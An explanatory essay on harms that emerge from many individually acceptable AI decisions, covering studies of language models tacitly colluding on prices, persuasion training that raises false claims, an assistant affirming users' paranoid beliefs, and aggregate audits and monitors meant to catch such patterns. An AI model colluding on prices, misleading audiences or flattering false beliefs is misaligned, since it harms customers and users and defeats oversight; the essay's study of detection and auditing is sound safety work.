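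The theorem assumes that there are only two sellers, that each can see the other's full mixture of prices, and that buyers purchase the same amount however high the price goes. The researchers extend it to a market where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, provided that buyers are sensitive enough to price. They prove only that South earns at least about 1% of what a monopolist would, which is much weaker than their numerical result. The claim that prices approach monopoly levels therefore rests on calculations for up to 200 possible prices.

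If both stations use common no-regret algorithms, the theory predicts that prices will eventually become competitive. But the proof allows for a very long wait, with a factor of k^(3k), where k is the number of possible prices. With 20 possible prices, that factor has 79 digits. A regulator who reviewed each station's program alone would have little reason to reject either, since one learns from experience and the other ignores its rival. The high price comes from pairing the two programs, which makes this a composition gap.

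### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary language models would keep prices high. Two copies of GPT-4 each set a price for one firm over 300 periods. Each saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had left for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The models had no way to communicate except through prices.

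Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. Both stressed long-run profit, and the second also pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was about 1.69 with the second set and higher with the first, where total profits came close to a monopolist's.

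The models' notes suggested a strategy of avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers rewound the runs, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by 0.038. The models also tended to follow a rival's price cut with a small one of their own. Unlike South's fixed mixture, this behaviour is consistent with punishing a rival for cutting prices, though nobody asked the models to do that.

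The effect persisted when the researchers repeated the test in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and profits were about 43% of the way.

A check on one price at a time would probably miss this. If the rival charges 1.80, then 1.79 is a sensible price. Fish and colleagues also point out that a merchant who worried about collusion might ask the model whether it would take part. When they asked ChatGPT, it said no. Several merchants could hear that answer, use the model in good faith, and still end up overcharging their customers together. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found across nine models that honest-looking reasoning and competitive prices don't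 reliably go together. (Researchers have also proposed statistical tests of the prices themselves.)

These markets are much tidier than real ones, where competitors differ from one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied those differences using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They called an agent patient if it was instructed to maximise profit over a long period.

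| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices depended on the agents having similar aims and information, and largely disappeared with five sellers. Using models of different sizes didn't bring prices down, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price. The drop with five sellers is encouraging for crowded markets, but less so for a town with three pharmacies, especially if all three buy the same pricing service.

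Evidence from real markets is thinner and mostly concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others of German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing raised margins only if all the local competitors had adopted it. That fits the idea that the combination matters more than any one station's program. The parties don't have to be competitors. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The combined strategies harmed customers, though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

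### Accurate diagnoses that raise the bill

Medicare Advantage, part of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, shows how a total can drift. The government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member. It pays more for members with higher risk scores, which depend partly on the diagnosis codes the insurer submits. This is meant to pay insurers fairly for covering sick people, so that they have no reason to avoid them. In 2025, 55% of eligible people were in Medicare Advantage. The rest had traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for each service directly.

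CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, can audit the codes record by record. Auditors check whether the medical records of a sample of members support the diagnoses the insurer submitted. This is the right way to find unsupported codes, which are local errors whether they come from fraud or carelessness.

A supported code can also raise the total. Suppose traditional Medicare and a private insurer each cover 1,000 people, the two groups are equally sick, and 150 people in each have mild kidney disease. Doctors in traditional Medicare record it for 100 of them, since the code makes little difference to their pay. The insurer looks harder and records all 150, with a laboratory test to support each one. It also submits ten codes for people who don't have the disease. If each code adds $2,000, the insurer receives $320,000, compared with the $200,000 it would receive if it coded as traditional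 Medicare's doctors do.

A perfect record-by-record audit finds the ten false codes and recovers $20,000. The other $100,000 comes from 50 accurate diagnoses, which the auditor has no reason to reject. Recording them may help the patients. But the payment formula is based on the coding habits of traditional Medicare, so the government now pays more for people who are no sicker. Comparing the two groups reveals the full $120,000 difference but doesn't show which ten codes are false.

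MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly report of a commission that advises Congress, makes this kind of comparison for the whole country. It projects that the government will pay private insurers $615 billion in 2026, which is $76 billion, or 14%, more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for $22 billion of the difference. The commission projects risk scores about 10% higher for people in private plans than for similar people in traditional Medicare. CMS cuts all the private plans' scores by 5.9% to correct for this, which leaves them about 4% too high, since 1.10 × 0.941 is about 1.04.

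Favourable selection accounts for $57 billion. It occurs when people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. Suppose two people have the same diabetes code, but one rarely sees a doctor. He may not mind a plan with a short list of approved doctors, and if he joins, the insurer receives the payment for an average diabetic. His code is correct, and neither he nor the insurer has to change anything. (Without favourable selection and coding, the commission estimates, private plans would have cost $3 billion less than traditional Medicare, which is why the parts add up to $76 billion.)

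Insurers code differently, so no single cut can be right for all of them. After the cut, an insurer that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does gets scores about 6% too low, while one that codes 20% higher still gets scores about 13% too high. In 2024, eight organisations averaged more than 20% above traditional Medicare, while 16% of members were in plans that coded less intensively than the cut assumed. MedPAC adds that heavier coding lets a plan offer more extra benefits and attract more members. As with the contractors that close files, a plan that never changed its coding could lose ground to one that had always coded more.

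The commission's estimate is open to dispute because nobody can observe what the same people would have cost in the other system. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at 1.5–2%. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's) also reports that CMS leaders published their own estimates this year. If the lower figure is comparable to the commission's 4%, the cost of coding would be roughly $8–11 billion instead of $22 billion. The advocacy group has an interest in a low figure, but the gap shows how much an aggregate estimate can depend on its method.

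The commission also says it often can't separate thorough record-keeping from fraud and other causes. Its comparison can help set the overall level of payment but doesn't show whom to prosecute. Record-by-record audits can show that, but even if they removed every false code, supported codes and all of the favourable selection would remain.

AI could raise the total further without adding false codes. Software that drafts a doctor's notes during a visit might point out an old test result that supports another diagnosis. If the doctor checks the result and agrees, the code is accurate. The commission's figures count all codes together, so they don't show how much such software has contributed. If doctors in traditional Medicare recorded the same extra diagnoses, CMS could lower the payment for each code to offset them. But the government would overpay if private insurers adopted the software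 first or used it more.

### Messages trained to win

The harms in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) are different because a reader could see many of them in a single message. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people with different personalities each chose the one they preferred. Training then reinforced the winner. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

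The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked both equally. Another language model checked each message against its source, such as the product description, for false claims. These are the results for the version that learned from the audience's thoughts:

| Task and model | Win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
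|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate nearly tripled. Llama's posts became more accurate while also winning more often, so competition doesn't always make messages less honest. The gain in persuasion extended from simulated readers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

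A per-message check could have caught the false claims, since the researchers found them by checking messages individually. If a company sent a million of Llama's pitches, training would add about 3,200 misleading ones, for a total of 26,000, and a perfect fact-checker would reject them all. A per-message check could also have caught the posts that encouraged harmful behaviour, which rose from 1.60% to 1.86% for Qwen and from 0.98% to 1.37% for Llama. These are missed local errors rather than a composition gap, so better task-level verification would help a great deal.

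Populist rhetoric is harder to classify. It rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's election messages and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. A candidate may attack the elite in a speech without saying anything false, and a reviewer who rejected every such message would be taking sides. But if every campaign optimized its messages this way, politics could become angrier than most voters wanted. The experiment can't show whether that would happen because it tested pairs of messages, not a whole campaign.

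If a fact-checker rejected every false pitch, training would teach the models to write the most persuasive true ones, such as pitches that praise a laptop's screen and leave out its short battery life. The researchers didn't test this, but it is a reason to expect that some misleading pitches would still pass, because they would rely on omissions the fact-checker doesn't check for.

### Ordinary regulatory failures

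Someone could fairly object that all of this can happen without AI. Shops kept prices high together long before computers, and advertisers have always exaggerated. Medicare began making risk-based payments to private plans in 1985, and MedPAC says those payments have never, in total, been less than traditional Medicare would have cost. On this view, the remedy is better competition law and a better payment formula, and the quality of checks on AI is irrelevant.

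The objection is right about the incentives. An insurer gains from an extra diagnosis, whether a nurse or a program finds it, because of a formula that people wrote. People also have to decide what the total should be, with or without AI. Familiar remedies can work too. CMS phased in a new formula between 2024 and 2026, and the commission estimates that it reduced the effect of heavier coding by 2.9 percentage points each year. The new formula was the main reason the commission's estimate of the extra cost fell from 20% for 2025 to 14% for 2026, though newer data on risk scores also contributed.

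AI lets a bad incentive affect more acts. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient can't search twenty years of records for another diagnosis, and this used to limit how many diagnoses doctors coded. Software can search those records before every visit. If it adds a supported code for one patient in fifty, few doctors will notice, but the government will pay for a million extra codes for every 50 million patients.

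Earlier pricing algorithms often needed long and costly training before they learned to keep prices high, while Fish and colleagues' language models did so within 300 periods with no special training. That is nearly six years for a shop that changes its prices weekly, or 12 and a half days for one that changes them hourly.

Shared models may be the most important change, because they can make many organisations move in the same direction at once. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that people can be worse off when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has. It also cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices when they would have earned more by differing, while human players learned to differ. In the paper's simulated freight market, AI agents strongly favoured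 the same companies on the first day, but whether those companies stayed dominant depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. Institutions can therefore correct some of the sameness that a shared model creates, if they respond soon enough.

They may not respond soon enough. The commission's report of March 2026 used risk scores from 2024 and projected later ones. If several large insurers had adopted the same documentation software in 2025, the 2024 scores couldn't have shown its effect. If the software had raised risk scores by 3% in a year, it would have cancelled about a year's progress from the new formula.

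## Auditing the aggregate

Medicare's advisers found the extra cost of private plans by comparing whole populations, because no single insurer's records showed it. An aggregate audit like this one examines the combined result of many actions, using data that isn't available to any single check. Researchers have proposed several such audits for AI systems. Most have only been described or simulated, but Anthropic already searches for patterns across its users' conversations, and governments have long audited benefits decisions and banks.

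### What an audit of the total needs

To audit its million decisions, the benefits agency would have to choose a quantity to watch, such as the share of eligible people who receive the allowance rather than the average decision time.

The agency also needs a baseline. If 96% of eligible people get paid, that may be better or worse than before the AI caseworkers arrived. The agency could get a good baseline by sending one claim in fifty, chosen at random, to human caseworkers. The two groups of claimants would then be alike, so a lasting difference in their outcomes would come from whether an AI or a human decided their claims. The agency has to arrange this early, because in ten years it may have no human caseworkers left. Even this baseline misses harm that both groups share. For example, if AI-written appeals overwhelm the appeals office, both groups wait equally long.

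The agency must measure the quantity with a method that doesn't repeat the reviewers' bias. Phoning silent claimants, for example, would avoid mistakes that a second reading of the same files might repeat. The agency also needs enough cases to tell a consistent lean from chance. To trace the cause, it needs records of which version of the model decided each claim and what letters that version sent. Somebody also needs the authority to change the caseworkers' instructions when the total goes wrong.

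The agency can test its audit before relying on it. As future work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise for AI research in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The agency could do the same with copies of old files, by slightly biasing the decisions and checking whether its auditors notice.

### How many cases it takes

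The AI caseworkers in the earlier example pay claimants £1 too little on average, while single payments differ from a panel's by about £100. In units of £100, the lean μ is 0.01 and the noise σ is 1. Suppose the agency will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding the lean. Those choices contribute 1.96 and 0.84 to the formula for the number of claims that the panel has to decide again:

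n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/μ)² = (2.8/0.01)² = 78,400

The number rises with the square of the noise divided by the lean, so small leans quickly become expensive to find.

| Average underpayment | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| £10 | 784 |
| £3 | about 8,700 |
| £1 | 78,400 |
| £0.10 | 7,840,000 |

Finding an underpayment of ten pence would take nearly eight years' worth of claims. The calculation also assumes that the panel decides the same claims as the caseworkers. If the agency instead compared claims decided by AI with separate claims decided by people, both averages would be uncertain, so it would need twice as many claims in each group, even if payments within each group varied by only £100.

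A biased panel causes worse trouble. If the panel's own payments are too low by b, the audit measures μ − b. When the panel shares 80% of the caseworkers' bias, detecting the remaining 0.002 takes 1.96 million claims. If it shares all of the bias, the audit measures zero on average, and checking more claims, even every claim the agency has ever decided, would only make the agency more confident that nothing was wrong.

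Bias that varies from panel to panel also sets a limit. Suppose the panel's members all took the same training course, so that any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.0001. The uncertainty in the average is then

σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

which never falls below σ√ρ, or 0.01. That is as large as the lean itself, so even an unlimited number of claims would reveal the lean only about 17% of the time. The agency would do better to train several panels separately. It would need at least eight, however many claims each of them read.

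### Random reviews at the veterans' board

Public agencies have traditionally relied on appeals to reveal mistakes. But appeals come from people who received a decision, disagreed with it and had the energy to contest it. Claimants who never sent a second doctor's letter have mostly dropped out by then. An appeal court also decides one case at a time, so it can correct a claimant's decision without finding out how many others had the same problem.

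A random sample doesn't depend on who complains. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputed claims for veterans' benefits, picked 5% of its judges' draft decisions at random and had a team of staff lawyers check them for legal errors before issuing them. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus used the random selection as a natural experiment. They compared reviewed and unreviewed cases in a set of nearly 600,000 and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board.

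The sample was random and easily large enough. The researchers' explanation, based on the board's internal records, is that the reviews also produced the board's official accuracy figure, so the aim of a good figure conflicted with correcting errors. An office that counts its own errors looks better if it counts fewer of them. This is Goodhart's law applied to the audit itself, and it could happen to any audited total. Managers at the benefits agency would have a reason to define eligibility narrowly if the agency rewarded them for the share of eligible people who got paid. It would be safer for an outside body to choose the sample and publish the figure, and for managers not to know in advance which regions it would examine.

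The board's reviewers also read one decision at a time, so they could have estimated the local error rate very accurately and still missed a composition gap.

### Patterns across a million conversations

Anthropic's Clio compares many conversations with one another to find patterns in how people use the company's assistant, Claude, without staff having to read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio converts each summary into a point in a mathematical space, where similar summaries lie close together, and groups neighbouring points. A model then writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, and another model removes any whose description still contains private information.

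The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough to run such an audit often.

Clio has found at least one real composition gap. It grouped conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff looked into the accounts, they concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and removed them. Staff could investigate the accounts because Clio's safety searches leave out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and allow a few authorised people to trace a group back to its accounts.

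The search worked because the spam accounts resembled one another. Clio is much less useful for rare events, since a single case of extreme misuse doesn't form a group. It also analyzes only what people type. If thousands of users took the same bad investment advice, Clio might find the conversations but wouldn't detect the losses. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent, and that staff should treat its results as leads to investigate.

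Publishing results from such a tool carries a privacy risk. The researchers say that formal guarantees, such as differential privacy, are difficult to give for free-form descriptions, so they rely on several layers of protection and on tests. An audit of 5,000 conversations produced no groups with private data. A determined attacker might still obtain some, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries of this kind. A regulator that wanted outsiders to check Anthropic's findings would have to weigh this risk against the benefit.

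### Conversations that users liked

An auditor can also define a harm first and then look for it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

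Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 out of 100 million conversations a day. In a typical group of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agents were following them. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

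The sample is large enough to detect fairly small changes. If Anthropic repeated the survey with another 1.5 million conversations, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.076% to 0.085%, assuming the conversations were independent and the rating method stayed the same.

The researchers had no random sample of past conversations, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people discussed can't explain all of it. It began around the time Anthropic released new models but took several months, and the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who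 leaves ratings had changed. An institution that may want to audit a trend later has to start keeping a random sample now.

Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average. A company that checked its assistant by asking whether each user was satisfied would have seen nothing wrong, and might have trained the assistant to do more of the same. Ratings fell well below average only when people had acted on the advice, often with signs of regret.

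The study has two weaknesses as an aggregate audit. First, Claude rated conversations with Claude, and the rater may share the biases of the model it rated. Over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this check could miss a consistent tendency to rate "moderate" cases as "mild". Second, the study looked at each conversation separately. A severe case is usually visible in its own transcript, which makes it a local error that task-level checks missed. Sharma and colleagues warn that small influences can compound when someone uses an assistant repeatedly, but they couldn't measure this without linking a person's conversations.

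### Testing a seller's prices

For markets, economists have proposed an audit based on how much profit a seller gives up. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, suggest that regulators require every seller that uses a pricing algorithm to keep records and pass a statistical test. In each round, the record contains the price, the sales, and the probabilities with which the algorithm might have chosen other prices. The test estimates the seller's calibrated regret, which is the most it could have gained by following a fixed rule for replacing its prices:

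regret = max over σ of the average of [profit at price σ(p) − profit at price p]

Here σ is a rule such as "whenever you charged £1.80, charge £1.60 instead". Suppose a shop pays £1 for each item and sells 40 a day at £1.80, making a profit of £32 a day. If it could have sold 60 a day at £1.60, it would have made £36, so its regret is at least £4 a day. A shop that competes hard would have lowered the price. High regret over a long period suggests the shop is either colluding or setting prices badly.

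This audit would catch South, the petrol station that kept prices high by setting its own at random. Given North's high prices, South would have earned much more by always charging slightly less than North. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) points out that sellers can't all have negligible calibrated regret while their prices stay above the competitive level. In this setting, checking each seller does establish something about the whole market, as long as every seller has to pass. This approach also avoids a common obstacle to aggregate audits, because the regulator can test each seller's records separately and competitors never have to share them.

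The original test worked only if the algorithm gave every possible price some chance of appearing in every round. The 2025 version drops this condition and assumes the worst about prices that the seller never tried. This puts the burden on the seller to show that it was competing.

A seller can still pass by appearing to have higher costs. If the shop's items might have cost £1.40 each, a price of £1.80 would earn £16 a day and a price of £1.60 only £12, so the regret disappears. Any cost above £1.20 would make £1.80 the more profitable price. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where learning algorithms that kept prices high passed the test once the auditor allowed a wide enough range of costs. The test also needs a lot of data, so they think it suits online markets with frequent sales. They have not tried it on real sellers.

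Other audits assume the auditor has different access. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) considers a regulator that can query a frozen pricing program for its price in each market situation, but knows nothing about demand or how the seller trained the program. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) suggests that market prices alone may be enough to detect collusion in its simulations. There, the auditor can generate competitive and collusive prices for comparison, a clean baseline that regulators of real markets rarely have.

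Even a reliable test might not give a regulator any power to act. In the United States, sellers generally break the law on collusion only if they communicate or agree. Two programs that reach high prices by monitoring the market haven't done either. Hartline and colleagues therefore want to make failing the audit an offence in itself.

### Agents that move together

Buhl and colleagues suggested looking for suspicious correlations between an AI system's outputs over long periods. This is easy when the auditor knows what independent choices would look like. For example, if the city's purchasing assistant gave Alder 2,700 of its 10,000 orders when independent choices would give it about 2,500, the excess would be more than four standard deviations.

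An aggregate audit of a market has to examine agents together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof of why. Suppose two bidders each bid between £0 and £100, with every amount equally likely. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages about £67. If they always bid the same amount, it averages £50, and the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. Each bidder's own bids follow the same distribution in both cases. A test that uses only one bidder's history and wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will therefore flag 5% of colluding ones too, however long the history is.

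Bidders don't need to exchange messages to do this, since two copies of one model may react to public information in the same way. To test that, Xu and colleagues ran 20 language models in simulated auctions, each with three sets of instructions. They removed the part of each bid that an auditor could predict from the order's features and measured the correlation in what was left. The correlation averaged 0.053 between copies of the same model and 0.0001 between different models. The effect disappeared when they made the models' choices more random, which suggests an easy remedy for companies that use copies of one model.

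The calibrated regret test doesn't solve the problem. Honest bidders also bid somewhat erratically, so they have some regret too. In the researchers' simulations, bidding alike never raised regret above that ordinary level, so a test lenient enough to pass honest bidders also passed the colluding ones.

Comparing bidders in pairs works perfectly in the simulations but is harder in real markets. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 companies and programs that compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. If honest bidders were independent, a correlation of about 0.025 would have stood out. But so many pairs were correlated for apparently lawful reasons that an auditor would have to ignore correlations below 0.50, and perhaps below 0.81, to keep false alarms to 5%. Collecting more data didn't lower this threshold. The language models' correlation of 0.053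 would be far too small to notice in such a market.

The researchers conclude that regulators should count how many independent decision-makers a market has instead of trying to separate conspiracy from innocent similarity. One measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one owner controls two of them, the true score is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. In the Ethereum data, 40 apparent bidders belonged to at most 23 operators, and grouping them by operator raised the index from about 0.07 to 0.23. The paper is a preprint, its count of bidders covers a single day, and the bidders weren't language models. But the benefits agency could use the idea immediately. If its ten contractors all run the same model, it should plan for their errors as if it had one contractor.

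### Condensing a body of research

The aggregate can be a body of evidence. For example, a company might have 10,000 AI-written papers on whether its next model is safe, far more than its staff can read. Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which an AI agent would periodically write a few new papers designed to capture the lessons of the whole collection. To score them, a separate agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. Developers could train the first agent to improve this score, and people would then have a small set of papers they could check properly.

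Nobody has reported trying this yet. It could make linked results easier to combine, because reviewers would have fewer of them. But papers score higher for agreeing with the collection, so if all 10,000 papers share a false assumption, new papers will score well by repeating it.

The score could also favour the typical result over the important one. Suppose 9,990 papers report that the model behaved well and ten report that it tried to deceive its testers. A summary that predicts good behaviour every time is right about 99.9% of the papers. The developer would have to give extra weight to surprising conclusions, or have people read a random sample of the originals as well. People could also repeat one or two key experiments themselves to get evidence that didn't pass through the same AI system.

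### Circuit breakers for markets of agents

Some totals may change too quickly for yearly audits. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes hypothetical networks of markets where AI agents trade with one another. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often couldn't supervise them as they act and would have to set limits in advance.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits for a whole market of AI agents. A monitoring system would track figures such as how often agents trade, how much of a resource one group controls, and how quickly agents create new tools. When a figure crossed a threshold, a circuit breaker would slow or stop activity. It might begin by raising fees or limiting requests for a few very active agents, and in the worst case pause everything that wasn't essential. Trading would resume once overseers understood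 the problem. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers when prices fall sharply, but the paper doesn't test its version for agents.

Circuit breakers suit sudden failures better than drift. Suppose one halts trading whenever prices rise by 20% in a day. If prices rise by 0.1% a day, they will be 44% higher after a year without ever triggering the breaker. A breaker that compared prices with their level on 1 January would halt trading on about day 183. Somebody would then have to decide when that level is out of date, since people may have good reasons to pay more after a year.

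Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents so that they couldn't plan around it. Secrecy is a reasonable defense against steered drift, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the thresholds are sensible.

They also want agents to carry identities tied to a legal owner, and to record every transaction in a ledger that nobody can alter. Overseers could then trace a harmful outcome through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it. This would help when one agent starts the trouble. In a composition gap, no single decision causes the harm, so a general charge may work better because no one has to identify which action was to blame. For example, the paper suggests making agents pay a fee when they add redundant material to a shared database, because each addition makes searches slightly worse for everyone.

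### One bank and all the banks

Bank supervisors have already had to deal with harm that no single bank causes on its own. Suppose a bank must keep its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, at 5% of its assets. It has £100 million of assets and £5 million of capital, and then loses £1 million. Its remaining £4 million of capital supports only £80 million of assets, so it sells £19 million of the £99 million it has left. A supervisor who looked at this bank alone would approve, because the sale makes it safer. But if every bank does the same, prices fall, and they all lose more capital and have to sell again.

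After the 2008 financial crisis, governments supplemented the supervision of individual banks with macroprudential supervision, which covers the financial system as a whole. One of its tools is the countercyclical capital buffer, which makes banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends watching the ratio of total private credit to national income. The recommended buffer starts when this ratio is two percentage points above its long-run trend and reaches 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at ten points above.

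This gives supervisors most of what an aggregate audit needs: a quantity, a baseline, data that every bank must report, and a measure they can impose on all banks without proving that any one of them did wrong. The baseline is the weakest part, since nobody can be sure during a boom how much of the growth will last. Some supervisors also lack the authority to impose the measure. The European Systemic Risk Board, for example, can issue warnings and recommendations but can't order banks to hold more capital.

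In 2000, Spain introduced an early countercyclical buffer, which made banks set aside more money against future losses while times were good. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) found in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* that in the crisis that followed, an extra percentage point of capital buffer led a bank to supply about nine percentage points more credit to firms, and those firms kept more of their workers. This is good evidence that acting on a total can reduce harm. However, the buffers weren't enough to prevent a Spanish banking crisis, and the researchers also found that some lending moved to lenders that the rule affected less.

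AI has nothing equivalent to the banks' reports. Anthropic and its competitors can each search their own conversations, but a person who asks three companies' assistants the same question appears as three unrelated users. A regulator could ask each company for the same few counts, as bank supervisors do, without collecting the conversations.

### What EU law asks companies to measure

Two European Union laws impose duties concerning "systemic risk". The AI Act uses the term for the risk of large effects across the EU from the most capable general-purpose models, including effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

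The Act does not require developers to measure any total. A more detailed voluntary code of practice from 2025 names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation of large populations comes closest to an aggregate risk, while the other three mostly concern what a model could do in a single disastrous case. Incident reports can also miss aggregate harm, because when 3,000 claimants quietly give up, there may be no incident to report.

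The benefits agency's caseworkers would fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover decisions about eligibility for public benefits. Once those rules apply, the supplier of such a system will have to monitor how it performs in use and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. This monitoring is meant to show whether the system still complies with the Act. It could also help find composition gaps, but a supplier could do it thoroughly without counting how many eligible people never got paid.

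The Digital Services Act is closer to an aggregate audit. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, how their services, including their algorithms, affect matters such as elections, public debate, public health and users' mental well-being. The companies must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit of their compliance. Approved researchers can request data, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

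This gives the EU the authority that many proposals lack. But the law lets each company choose what to count and what to compare it with, so a company can pick a measure that makes it look good. Each company also assesses only its own service. If five platforms each make public debate slightly angrier, all five might reasonably report a small effect, and no company has a duty to add up the effects.

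### Who pays for checking

Checking the total costs money, and the organisation that pays often isn't the one that benefits. If each of the agency's 78,400 checks costs £30 in staff time, the audit costs about £2.4 million. It would find a lean of about £1 million a year, which makes it worthwhile for claimants if the lean would otherwise have lasted three years. The agency has less reason to pay, because it has been saving that £1 million a year.

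Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the work stays high because it depends on human time. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. A firm that uses unchecked AI keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk, so checking too little can be rational for each firm. Competition also discourages checking. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents with careful safety checks may be slower and more expensive, and lose business to agents without them.

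The argument comes from an economic model, and some firms do have good reasons to check. For example, an insurer that pays for an AI system's mistakes wants to know how many there are. Catalini and colleagues would strengthen those reasons by making firms liable for more of the harm. They also want governments to treat the means of verification as a public good. Liability works best where a court can connect a firm to a loss, so it should help more with wrongful payments than with a total that ten firms produced together. Public money is probably a more realistic way to audit such totals, as it is for bank supervision.

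AI could make audits much cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut, because AI systems that check one another may share blind spots and so give false confidence. The agency could limit the danger by using both an AI auditor and the expert panel. Suppose the AI auditor decides all million claims again, and its payments are usually within about £30 of what the panel would pay. The panel then has to check only enough claims to measure how far the AI auditor's payments lean too high or too low on average. With noise of £30 instead of £100, that takes (2.8 × 30)², or about 7,100 claims, and costs about £210,000.

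This still depends on having a panel. People learn to judge difficult claims by deciding easy ones, and Catalini and colleagues point out that firms remove this training when they automate junior work. If the agency stops hiring human caseworkers this year, it may have nobody qualified to sit on the panel in twenty years. If it sent one claim in fifty to caseworkers, they would have about 20,000 claims a year to learn on, and those claims would also provide the agency's baseline.
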